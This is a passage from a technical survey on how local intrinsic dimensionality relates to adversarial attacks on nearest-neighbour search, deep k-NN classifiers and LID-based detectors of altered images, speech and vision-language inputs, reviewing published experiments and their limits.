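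The image experiments in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* do not show which effect dominates in practice. The paper reduces every image to 25 features before comparing defences, partly because pruning by the maximum norm fails when features take only two values, and it reports no radii for the original images.

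## Neighbours in learned feature spaces and in retrieval

Many classifiers and search programs compare feature vectors instead of raw inputs. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each input into a feature vector, and the program ranks stored points by the distances between their feature vectors and the input's. Projection onto a few directions, as in the last example, is a simple encoder. An attacker can edit only the input, so the size of the edit needed depends on how far the feature vector must move and how strongly the encoder responds to changes in the input.

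*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* describes a classifier of this kind, which stores the output of one layer of a trained, frozen network for every training example. It passes a new input through the same layers and takes a vote among the k nearest stored outputs. Small changes to the input change the network's output only slightly. Such a network has trouble separating two very similar inputs from different classes, but k-NN can still place a sharp boundary between them.

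Image search works in much the same way. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) studies systems that resize an image, run it through a convolutional network, pool the output into one vector and scale that vector to length 1. They then rank stored images by inner product, which gives the same order as Euclidean distance for vectors of length 1.

### How much the input must change

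The Lipschitz constant of an encoder φ is the smallest number C for which

$$\|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\| \le C\,\|x'-x\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch a distance. Moving a feature vector by s therefore takes an input change of at least s/C.

Suppose an attacker edits a stored image whose feature vector is the 100th nearest to the query's, at a distance of 20. If the LID is 30, the vector typically has to move 14 per cent of that distance, or 2.8, to become the nearest. With C = 50, the edit to the image must then have a Euclidean length of at least 0.057. If the LID is 5, the vector typically has to move 12, and the edit must be at least 0.24 long.

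The same argument converts a robustness guarantee in feature space into one in input space. If a query's feature vector is at distance a from the nearest one of its own class and distance b from the nearest one of any other class, no input change smaller than (b − a)/(2C) can alter the label of a 1-NN classifier. A small C alone does not ensure robustness, because dividing every feature by 10 also divides C, a and b by 10, which leaves the guarantee unchanged.

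The required edit can be much larger than s/C, because C describes the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive input. For example, an encoder that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(50x_1, x_2)$ has C = 50. Moving the second feature by 2.8 takes an input change of 2.8, although s/C is only 0.056. For a deep network, C is also hard to calculate. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but it can be loose. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no input change is doubled by all ten.

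### Feature vectors that no input produces

Furon calculates how far a feature vector must move and assumes that the attacker can move it straight towards the anchor. An encoder may not allow this. For example, if it scales every vector to length 1, all its outputs lie on a sphere, and a straight line between two of them passes through points inside the sphere that the encoder cannot output. Suppose the vector starts at distance 1 from the anchor and must get within 0.858. The straight move has length 0.142, but the nearest point on the sphere that is close enough to the anchor is 0.160 from the starting point.

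Here the obstacle adds only 13 per cent. For other encoders, there may be no permitted input that produces a vector in the required region, since pixel values are bounded and a sentence can change only by whole characters or words. Even if such an input exists, it may look nothing like the attacker's original input. The attacker has some freedom, because the vector can lie anywhere closer to the anchor than the point at the target rank.

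### Early attacks on image features

Furon traces attacks on image search to Do and colleagues, who in 2012 kept a chosen image out of the results by exploiting how hand-designed SIFT descriptors record orientation. Sabour, Cao and colleagues then showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016) that an attacker could easily steer a neural network's features. They altered a source image so that its features approached those of an unrelated guide image. They changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the altered image still looked like the source.

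In a test on 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's label and gave it the guide's label in 95 per cent of cases. Sabour and colleagues then compared the nearest neighbours of the altered image and the guide. With the guide itself excluded, the two had the same three nearest neighbours in 71 to 91 per cent of pairs, depending on the network, and shared at least two of the three in 95 to 100 per cent. The altered image's features also looked typical of real images close to the guide. The attack depended partly on the network, since other networks misclassified 54 per cent of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

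Tolias and colleagues used a similar effect to hide what a user was searching for. They altered a picture of a flower so that its features matched those of a private photograph, and the search program returned identical or very similar results for both. This would let a user check whether a photograph was in a collection without uploading it. The attack also worked when the user did not know some parts of the system, such as how it pooled features or resized images, but Tolias and colleagues describe transfer to a completely unseen network as challenging.

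These attacks are weak evidence about LID. Two inputs with the same feature vector have the same neighbours, whatever the LID. An attacker who can move a feature vector nearly all the way to its target does not need the ranking to change after 10 per cent of the distance. Furon therefore names two separate weaknesses in retrieval: encoders that respond strongly to small edits, and neighbour lists that change after small moves in feature space. An experiment to isolate the effect of LID would have to limit the attacker to edits that move the features only a short way.

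### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduces DkNN, a classifier based on the idea that an attacker who controls the output of one layer of a network may find it harder to control several at once. For each layer of a trained network, DkNN finds the k training examples whose outputs at that layer are closest to the query's. A label has little support if many of these neighbours, across all layers, have other labels.

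DkNN judges that count by comparing it with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. If $\alpha_j$ is the number of the query's neighbours with a label other than j, the support for j is

$$p_j = \frac{\text{number of calibration examples with a count of at least } \alpha_j}{\text{number of calibration examples}}.$$

The program predicts the label with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's credibility. With four layers and k = 75, each query has 300 neighbours. If 24 of them disagree with the predicted label, and 15 of 750 calibration examples had 24 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 0.02. An adversarial input should have low credibility.

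Papernot and McDaniel first tested DkNN on images that three standard attacks produced to fool the underlying network. Each cell gives the accuracy of the network alone, then of DkNN.

| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
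| Carlini–Wagner (Euclidean norm) | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

DkNN was more accurate in every case, and most of its errors had low credibility. However, these attacks ignored the neighbours. When Papernot and McDaniel matched an image's first-layer output to that of an example from another class, they fooled DkNN on 19.6 per cent of digits and 70.0 per cent of house numbers. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous or had visibly changed class, so a different answer was not clearly wrong.

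Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found a more effective attack. The earlier attack matched one example at the first layer, which is unnecessary because DkNN only counts labels. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the count with a smooth approximation and used gradients to increase the number of wrong-class neighbours across all layers together. On MNIST, DkNN was 98.8 per cent accurate on unaltered images. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, the new attack reduced its accuracy to 17.4 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for the earlier attack. With changes of up to 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

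In Sitawarin and Wagner's example, most first-layer neighbours of the altered images still had the correct label, while almost all last-layer neighbours had the wrong one. The attack could succeed overall even if most neighbours at one layer had the correct label.

Rejecting every prediction with credibility below 0.1 let through only 28 per cent of the adversarial images made with changes of up to 0.2, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2 per cent. Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to raise credibility with their attack. When changes were limited to a Euclidean distance of about 3.5, the attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to 0.6 per cent, and DkNN's wrong answers had a mean credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for unaltered images.

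They also attacked an ordinary k-NN classifier that compared pixels. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, its accuracy was 85.1 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for DkNN. Under the Euclidean norm, successful perturbations had a mean length of 6.6 for pixel k-NN and 2.2 for DkNN. One would expect this difference if the network magnifies small changes, but a better attack on pixel k-NN might narrow it. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the encoder's sensitivity from that of the LID of its features.

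### Hubs

A hub is a stored point that appears in an unusually large number of neighbour lists. If every stored point has a list of its k nearest neighbours among the others, the average point appears in exactly k lists. If one point appears in thousands of lists, many others must appear in few or none.

Hubs are small in low dimensions because a point can be the nearest neighbour of only a few others. If two points have the same nearest neighbour p, their directions from p must differ by at least 60°, since otherwise one of them would be closer to the other than to p. In the plane, p can therefore be the nearest neighbour of at most six other points. In 24 dimensions the limit is 196,560.

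In high dimensions, points near the centre of the data are also more likely to be near neighbours of a query. In a standard Gaussian distribution with d dimensions, two random points are typically about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, while the centre is about $\sqrt d$ from each. The table shows how a stored point exactly at the centre would rank among a million other stored points, for a query at this typical distance from the centre.

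| Dimensions | Average number of stored points closer than the one at the centre |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76,000 |
| 50 | 290 |
| 100 | 0.5 |

In 100 dimensions, the central point would be the nearest neighbour of about 60 per cent of such queries. A real sample is unlikely to contain a point exactly at the centre, and the most central of a million points is typically about 6.8 away from it. By a rough calculation, that point would still be the nearest neighbour of one query in a few thousand, hundreds of times the average of one in a million.

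An attacker could create a hub by moving a stored item towards the centre. In the 100-dimensional example, a typical item would have to move 10 units, about 70 per cent of its distance from a typical query, whereas climbing from rank 100 to rank 1 for a single query takes only about 9 per cent. Creating a hub therefore requires a much larger change in feature space, but that one edit affects many queries. The LID at any one query does not determine the size of the edit needed, which also depends on how the queries are spread around the centre.

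Scaling vectors to length 1 rules out a position at the centre of the sphere, and if the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, no position on it has an advantage. But feature vectors may crowd towards one side. If their mean has length 0.5, a unit vector in the mean's direction has an average inner product of 0.5 with the queries, while a random stored vector averages only 0.25. Subtracting the mean from every vector largely removes this advantage. Tolias and colleagues consider some image search systems that include this step, but they do not present it as a defence against hubs.

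### Neighbourhood stability as a predictor of search accuracy

Vecchiato and Bruch (2026), in *Neighborhood Stability as a Measure of Nearest Neighbor Searchability*, study programs that divide the stored points into clusters and search only the clusters closest to the query. Such a program misses any true neighbour in a cluster it does not search. They define the stability of a cluster as the share of its points whose nearest neighbour is in the same cluster. This definition does not involve perturbation.

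Vecchiato and Bruch clustered each of 11 collections in eight ways and searched one cluster per query. Searches generally found more of the true neighbours when the clusters had higher average stability, and stability predicted accuracy better than two older measures of clustering quality. To judge a collection before clustering it, they calculated the same share for groups of 1,024 to 8,192 points, each made up of a sampled point and its nearest neighbours. The average over a collection had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 with the stability of the clusters found later. Because the link between stability and accuracy was measured among clusterings of the same data, these results give weaker support for comparing the search accuracy of different collections directly.

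A neighbourhood can count as stable even when a small change in distance would reorder its neighbours. If a point's nearest neighbour is in its own cluster at distance 1.000 and the next nearest is in another cluster at 1.001, the point counts as stable, just as it would if the second distance were 2. Moving the second neighbour closer by just over 0.001 reverses the order in the first case but not in the second. The measure uses only the order of neighbours, so squaring every distance leaves it unchanged, although this halves LID.

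### Search structures that withstand adaptive queries

Fast search programs can also fail even if nobody has perturbed the data or moved a query across a boundary. Many rely on random choices. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, uses random functions to sort points into buckets so that close points are likely to share one. The usual guarantee covers queries fixed in advance. An attacker who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers can learn about the random choices and find a query for which the program misses a close point. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack by Kapralov and others in which the number of queries needed grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of stored points.

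Andoni and colleagues design programs that answer such sequences correctly with high probability. Whenever some stored point lies within r of the query, the program must return a point within cr, where c is at least 1. One of their methods picks uniformly at random among the valid close points, so that its answers reveal little about its other random choices. Its running time grows with the ratio of the number of points within cr to the number within r. Under the power law, this ratio is about $c^\ell$ if the collection is large enough. For c = 2, that is 32 at an LID of 5 and about a million at an LID of 20.

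Another method avoids this dependence by splitting the data into groups and keeping about $\sqrt Q$ copies of a search structure to answer Q queries. It combines the copies' answers using differential privacy, which adds noise to hide the influence of any one copy. For binary data and c = 2, its search time grows as $n^{0.6}$, compared with $n^{0.33}$ for ordinary hashing. An improved version divides the space between r and cr into thin shells, which reduces the exponent from 0.6 to about 0.55 for c = 2 and from 0.51 to 0.33 for c = 10.

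These guarantees do not make a ranking or a label robust. If an attacker moves the query so that its true nearest neighbour changes, a correct program returns the new neighbour. Approximation can add uncertainty when LID is high. With c = 1.1 and an LID of 50, about 117 stored points lie within cr of the query for every one within r. The program may return any of them, and their labels may differ.

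*Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) explains why returning a point is harder than estimating a distance. A program can protect its random choices by adding noise to a distance, but not to the identity of a stored point. A small change in the query also changes distances only slightly, but it can change which point is nearest or furthest. The paper's method for finding distant points builds enough independent data structures to cover every possible query with high probability. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker sees all the random choices, while methods based on differential privacy can fail once those choices leak.

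## Using local intrinsic dimensionality to detect adversarial inputs

Researchers have also used LID to detect altered inputs. The detector estimates LID around each input and flags the input if the estimate is unusual for unaltered data. This only works if an attack changes the input's LID, which does not follow from the earlier results on how easily neighbours change rank.

### Vulnerability before an attack and LID after it

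The ranking results show that a small relative perturbation can reorder the neighbours of an unaltered query if its LID is high. LID-based detection instead assumes that altering an input raises its LID, an assumption that neither implies the ranking results nor follows from them.

An attack can be easy without raising LID. If the data fill 50 dimensions evenly, a small relative perturbation is typically enough to make the 100th-nearest point the nearest. LID is 50 both before and after the perturbation, so an LID estimate does not detect it.

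An LID estimate can also rise without any change in the ranking. In the earlier example of a plane of data, moving a query straight up from the plane to height h adds h² to every squared distance, so the order of the neighbours and the k-NN label stay the same. But the Hill estimate with many neighbours rises from 2 to about 2.1 for h = 0.1w, 3.7 for h = 0.5w and 20 for h = 0.9w, where w is the distance from the moved query to the farthest neighbour used. Before the move, the ranking was also hard to change, since the LID was only 2.

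A high estimate may therefore mean that an input was altered or that it comes from a region where LID is naturally high. Several of the collections described earlier have a long tail of high LID values among ordinary queries, and a detector with a fixed threshold would flag some of these queries by mistake.

### Why an altered input might have higher LID

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) assume that normal data lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are coordinates, and argue that adversarial inputs tend to leave these surfaces. An attack can usually change every coordinate, and most directions lead off the input's original surface, so the altered input probably ends up slightly away from it. Its neighbours are then likely to come from several surfaces, because an input surrounded mostly by points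 from its original surface would probably keep its label. Together, these neighbours spread out in more directions than the points on any one surface, which should raise the LID estimate.

Ma and colleagues also assign the altered input a theoretical LID equal to the dimension of the adversarial region around it. But LID is undefined in a region without data, so the argument makes more sense as a prediction about estimates made from the available neighbours. As in the example of the plane, the size of the effect depends on how far the input is from the surface relative to its distance from those neighbours.

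The effect can disappear if the input moves farther. Suppose two classes fill parallel planes 2 units apart, and a query moves straight from one to the other. Halfway across, the Hill estimate is about 5.7 if the farthest neighbour used is 1.5 away. When the query reaches the second plane, the estimate is back to 2, although the label has changed.

### The 2018 detector

Ma and colleagues built their detector on a neural network already trained to classify images. They took a minibatch, a random set of 100 normal images, and made two altered copies of each image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size. For each image, at each layer of the network, they found the 20 or 30 normal images in the minibatch with the closest outputs and calculated a Hill estimate from their distances. This gave every image one estimate per layer, or 26 for the network trained on CIFAR-10. They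 then trained a logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of its inputs, to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones using these estimates. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also uses neighbours at several layers, but it counts their labels, while the LID detector uses only their distances.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the advantage of LID over density measures with a constructed pair of points, one normal and one adversarial. Both have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, the same mean distance to their neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), a measure that gives more weight to closer points. But the LID estimate is about 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

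The detector's estimates are rough. Twenty neighbours are a fifth of the minibatch, so they are not very local, and the sampling error is about 22 per cent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable with so few points, but argue that training the classifier more than compensates. The classifier only needs the values to differ consistently between normal and adversarial images. Minibatches of 1,000 gave better detection.

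They tested five attacks on three image datasets. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random adversarial image receives a higher score than a random normal or noisy one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 96.9% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| Repeated steps until the label changes | 99.6% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
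| Fixed number of repeated steps | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Changes to a few selected pixels | 92.2% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.6% |

In all 15 cases, the detector had a higher AUC than detectors based on kernel density, on the network's uncertainty, or on both. It beat the best of these by 0.2 to 14.5 percentage points. A detector trained only on the single-step attack also recognised the other four on CIFAR-10, with AUCs from 82 to 93 per cent.

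Random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations hardly changed the LID estimates. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner images became distinguishable only in the later layers, most clearly at the final one. The signal therefore seems to depend on how the network transforms a perturbation, not just on its size.

Ma and colleagues also tried an attack designed to lower the LID estimate while changing the label. It failed on all 1,000 images from each collection when the detector used every layer. When the detector used only one layer, the attack failed on 100 per cent of the MNIST images, 95.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2 per cent of the SVHN images. They concluded that an attacker gains nothing by taking LID into account.

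### Attacks that evaded it

An attack can fail to find an adversarial input that exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe defences that appear robust only because they make gradient-based attacks fail. They circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, report that Athalye et al. also found that the LID detector can miss adversarial inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

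Lu and colleagues tested whether training the detector on such inputs would fix it. They varied the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack and added the elastic-net attack, which also penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. For each detector in the table, they used the same attack and confidence setting in training and testing.

| Attack | Confidence setting | MNIST: AUC | MNIST: share detected | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: share detected |
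|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 89.2% | 58.6% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 | 78.6% | 36.8% | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40 | 81.9% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 40.4% |
| Elastic-net | 0 | 87.9% | 60.4% | 82.2% | 42.9% |
| Elastic-net | 20 | 79.0% | 36.5% | 87.1% | 46.9% |
| Elastic-net | 40 | 82.0% | 45.6% | 82.9% | 41.3% |

The original experiment's high score on CIFAR-10 recurred only for the Carlini–Wagner attack at the lowest confidence setting. A single detector trained on all five confidence settings did worse, detecting less than 45 per cent of the adversarial images in every test. The example of the two planes suggests a possible reason. An input that barely crosses the boundary may lie in the gap between classes, where LID estimates are high, while one that the network confidently misclassifies may lie among ordinary examples of the wrong class.

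Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on adversarial images made for a different network. It caught only 1 per cent of the low-confidence Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10, but this is a minor failure because the network under test still classified 96 per cent of them correctly. The result for high-confidence elastic-net images on MNIST is more serious, because nearly all of them fooled the network and the detector caught only 31 per cent.

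Ma and colleagues stated in their original paper that LID was mainly meant to characterise adversarial inputs, and that a pure defence would require stronger assumptions about the attacker. They also left attacks with different confidence levels to future work. These caveats are a fair answer to anyone who treats the detector as a finished security measure, but only a partial answer to Lu and colleagues, whose results also count against LID as a general description of adversarial inputs.

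### Bounds on the LID of a perturbed point

Weerasinghe and colleagues later looked for a mathematical reason why perturbed points should have higher LID. They consider an original point a, its perturbed position b and an unaltered reference point c. Let x be the distance from a to c, y the distance from b to c, and δx the length of the perturbation. If $F_b$ is the distance distribution around b, the power law gives

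$$\frac{F_b(y)}{F_b(\delta x)} \approx \left(\frac{y}{\delta x}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(b)}.$$

Taking logarithms and allowing a small tolerance η for departures from the power law leads to their bounds:

$$\frac{\ln\big(F_b(y)/F_b(\delta x)\big)}{\ln\big(\tfrac{y}{\delta x}+\eta\big)} \;\le\; \mathrm{LID}(b) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\big(F_b(y)/F_b(\delta x)\big)}{\ln\big(\tfrac{y}{\delta x}-\eta\big)}.$$

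The theorem requires a large enough sample, a perturbed point closer to a than to c, and an LID that exists, is positive and is continuous at b. These conditions exclude a point that has left the data's surface entirely, which is the case that Ma and colleagues' argument relies on.

Weerasinghe and colleagues infer from the bounds that LID rises with δ. A larger perturbation shrinks the denominators, but it also increases $F_b(\delta x)$ and so shrinks the numerators. If data fill ten dimensions evenly, these effects cancel. For example, the ratio of probabilities is 2¹⁰ when y is twice the length of the perturbation, and 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, when y is only 1.25 times that length. The formula without η gives 10 in both cases. The bounds are therefore compatible with a constant LID, and any increase must come from the arrangement of the data.

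In their experiments, they perturbed 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a gradient-based attack and estimated the distance distributions from samples of 1,000 or 5,000 images. The LID estimate and both bounds rose with δ on average. Only 5.6 per cent of the perturbations on MNIST and 0.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 brought the image closer to its reference point, which fits the idea that attacks move inputs away from normal data.

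The perturbations were up to 2.5 times the distance to a reference point at rank 50 or 500. When δ is close to zero, the bounds become numerically unstable. Weerasinghe and colleagues consider this unimportant because an attack must be large enough to affect a prediction. But when LID is high, a small δ can reorder neighbours, so the bounds are least informative where the ranking is easiest to change.

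### Dimension of gradients

*GradID* examines the gradient of the network's error, which lists how much the error would change with each weight. It hypothesizes that adversarial inputs lie where the error changes steeply, which confines their gradients to fewer directions. The intrinsic dimension of a set of gradients should therefore be lower for adversarial inputs than for normal ones. Ma and colleagues found higher LID for adversarial inputs, but they measured distances between layer outputs, so the two claims are compatible.

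To test an input, the program adds its gradient to a reference set of gradients from normal inputs and recalculates the set's average intrinsic dimension. It flags the input if the result is below the 10th or above the 90th percentile for normal inputs. Reported detection rates for five attacks ranged from 92.7 to 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 95.3 per cent on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

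The rates cover only adversarial inputs. By design, about 20 per cent of the normal inputs used to set the thresholds fall outside the accepted range, so roughly the same share of normal inputs should cause false alarms in use. The published algorithm also calculates each gradient from the input's true label. A deployed system does not have this label, and if it did, it could find misclassified inputs by comparing the label with the prediction. Using the true label may also make detection easier in the tests, since a misclassified input has a large error and therefore an unusual gradient.

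The paper acknowledges a primary focus on attacks that do not adapt to the detector and leaves stronger tests to future work.

### Speech recognition

Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, applied the layer-by-layer method to two speech encoders, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. They estimated LID for short frames of 918 recordings and combined the estimates into one value for each of 12 layers. A logistic regression then separated adversarial recordings from recordings with ordinary noise of similar strength.

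Ordinary noise also raised LID. With perturbations as strong as the speech, the average LID for WavLM rose by 10.5 and 16.0 under two kinds of attack, by 4.6 when a second person was talking and by 3.5 with background babble. For wav2vec 2.0, babble raised LID by 7.5, while one of the attacks raised it by only 6.2. High LID therefore does not always indicate an attack, although the pattern across layers can still help to identify one. The clearest differences were in the early layers, whereas the image detector on CIFAR-10 relied on the late ones.

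The detector's AUC was 100 per cent for the strongest perturbations and fell to between 78 and 98 per cent when the perturbation had a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The weakest attacks rarely damaged the transcription, so missing them matters less. At a tenth of the speech's amplitude, an attack designed to disrupt WavLM's transcription succeeded on 28 per cent of recordings, and the detector had an AUC of 97 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of these adversarial recordings, the detector also had to flag 20 per cent of the recordings with ordinary noise. If one recording in a thousand were adversarial and the rest had ordinary noise, it would raise about 200 false alarms for each attack it caught.

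Both attacks aimed to disturb the encoder or its transcription, and neither tried to avoid detection.

### Vision-language models

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, tested attackers who know the detector. They studied models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into vectors and place matching pairs close together. GeoDetect can use any of four scores: LID across several layers, the mean distance to the nearest neighbours, kernel density, or the Mahalanobis distance, which is a vector's distance from the average, adjusted for the spread of the data in each direction.

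Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' theory predicts that adversarial vectors lie farther from random normal vectors, on average, than unaltered ones do. Greater distance alone does not raise LID, because multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves LID unchanged. The theory therefore needs further assumptions to predict that adversarial vectors also have higher LID.

For a version of CLIP with a convolutional network, LID had an AUC above 99 per cent on all five image classification datasets against attacks not designed to evade the detector. The mean neighbour distance did at least as well in these tests. LID did better when an attack targeted the combined image and text representation of the ALBEF model. On Flickr30k, LID's AUC was 74 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for mean distance.

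In the tougher test, the attacker knew the model and the detector but not which normal images would serve as the reference set. The attacker tried to keep the detection score low. The table gives the AUC of the LID score for attacks on images in two retrieval collections.

| Model | Flickr30k: ordinary attack | Flickr30k: attacker knows the detector | COCO: ordinary attack | COCO: attacker knows the detector |
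|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional network | 98.5% | 83.8% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 99.4% | 31.6% | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| ALBEF | 95.0% | 71.8% | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| TCL | 90.9% | 77.2% | 89.3% | 88.7% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the detector as robust. That is defensible for most of the COCO results, but not for the vision transformer on Flickr30k. The AUC there was 31.6 per cent, which is worse than guessing, because the detector usually scored adversarial images as more normal than unaltered ones. The mean-distance score also fell on Flickr30k, from at least 96 per cent for every model to between 51 and 68 per cent.

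Even the better results may overstate the protection. For the attack on ALBEF's combined representation on Flickr30k, LID's AUC rose from 74.3 to 89.8 per cent when the attacker took the detector into account. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the ordinary attack instead, so this increase suggests that the adapted attack was not the strongest available. Part of the increase may also come from the smaller reference sets that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used for ALBEF and TCL in the adapted tests.

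## Whether intrinsic dimension explains fragility in other classifiers

The 2016 theorem applies to a query that moves among stored points under Euclidean distance. Amsaleg and colleagues conjectured that the perturbation needed to change the answer also shrinks as LID rises for deep neural networks, for other classifiers of continuously distributed data and for other distance measures. They argued informally that if some transformation carries the data into a suitable Euclidean space, the theorem applies there, and reversing the transformation should carry the trend back to the original inputs.

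In an older explanation that does not involve LID, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each with weight 0.1. Changing every input by 0.01 in the most damaging direction moves the score by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs of weight 0.01, the weight vector has the same Euclidean length, but the same change per input moves the score by 1. In this account, vulnerability depends on the number of inputs.

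### Where the proof needs Euclidean distance and nearest neighbours

The proof covers the ball around the moved query with two other balls, and this step fails under some norms. Under the maximum norm, where balls are cubes, if the target differs from the query by the same amount in every coordinate, two cubes can cover the one around the moved query only if one of them contains all of it. The proof then gives no guarantee for any relative perturbation δ below 1/2, however high the LID.

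The trend itself can hold under a different norm. The success probability given earlier for evenly spread data also applies to the maximum norm, because balls shrink and nest in the same way under any norm. The two-ball step is needed only to extend the result to uneven data.

The last step of the argument depends on the nearest-neighbour rule, under which reaching rank 1 settles the label. A neural network's output depends instead on where training has put the decision boundary, which the ranks do not determine. Amsaleg and colleagues note that a point moved straight towards a target must eventually enter a region of the target's class, but this could take almost the whole distance to the target.

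The proposed transformation also has to preserve distances reasonably well. If it stretches every distance by a factor between c and C, a relative perturbation δ in the Euclidean space corresponds to at most (C/c)δ in the original space. For δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.15 when C/c is 3, but 5 when C/c is 100, which is too large to be useful. A network layer that gives two different inputs the same features has c = 0 and cannot be reversed.

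### The gap between intrinsic dimension and the number of coordinates

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that classifiers can be fragile when the data have low intrinsic dimension. In their model, the data form clusters, each with a class label. The inputs have d coordinates, but within a cluster they vary in only ℓ directions, apart from slight noise. The dimension gap is g = d − ℓ. Each cluster has its own random shift, with variance τ² in every coordinate.

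They study a network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence by gradient descent. The trained weights are weighted sums of the training inputs, so they include components of the cluster shifts that point away from the data's surface. For ordinary inputs from one cluster, these components only add a nearly constant amount to each hidden unit's input. But an attacker who moves the input off the surface can use them to change the output.

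Haldar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the network classifies ordinary inputs correctly but an attack off the surface can still succeed. Ignoring constants and factors that depend on the clusters' number and class balance, the attack needs a perturbation v no larger than

$$\|v\|_2 \sim \frac{\ell}{\sqrt{g\tau^2}}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty \sim \frac{\ell\sqrt{2\ln(2g)}}{g\tau}.$$

The table gives the values of these expressions for ℓ = 100 and τ² = ℓ/d. Only the changes down each column are meaningful, because the expressions omit constants.

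| Coordinates d | Euclidean bound | Maximum-norm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.1 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 10.3 | 0.96 |
| 200,000 | 10.0 | 0.11 |

The Euclidean bound soon levels off, but the maximum-norm bound keeps falling because the attacker spreads a perturbation of nearly constant length over more and more coordinates.

The theorem requires gτ² to exceed about 2,870 even with two clusters. Since τ² can be at most of order ℓ/d, the intrinsic dimension must be at least of order 2,870 too. Haldar and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 9 to 38, depending on the method. Their simulations also fall outside the theorem's conditions, with gτ² below 100, so they test whether the trend holds more generally.

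The simulations measured the attack strength that reduced accuracy to 10 per cent. With ℓ fixed at 100, adding coordinates made the network more vulnerable to attacks off the surface, as predicted. With d fixed at 2,000, raising ℓ made the network more robust.

They then added a grey border to MNIST images, which increased the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 or more in some cases without changing the distance between any two images. A convolutional network trained on the padded images failed under smaller Euclidean perturbations as the border grew, until the effect levelled off. LID cannot explain this, because padding leaves every neighbour distance the same. The robustness radius of a 1-NN classifier would not change, since altering the border of a query adds the same amount to its squared distance from every stored image.

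Haldar and colleagues instead varied the resolution of photographs of dogs and churches. Increasing it from 64 to 320 pixels per side raised the number of coordinates from 12,288 to 307,200, but raised one estimate of intrinsic dimension only from 20.9 to 22.8. The networks had the same architecture and about 99 per cent accuracy at every resolution, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attacks with the same maximum change per pixel. This comparison controls well for ordinary accuracy, but larger photographs also contain finer detail that a network may learn to rely on.

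### Higher-resolution images

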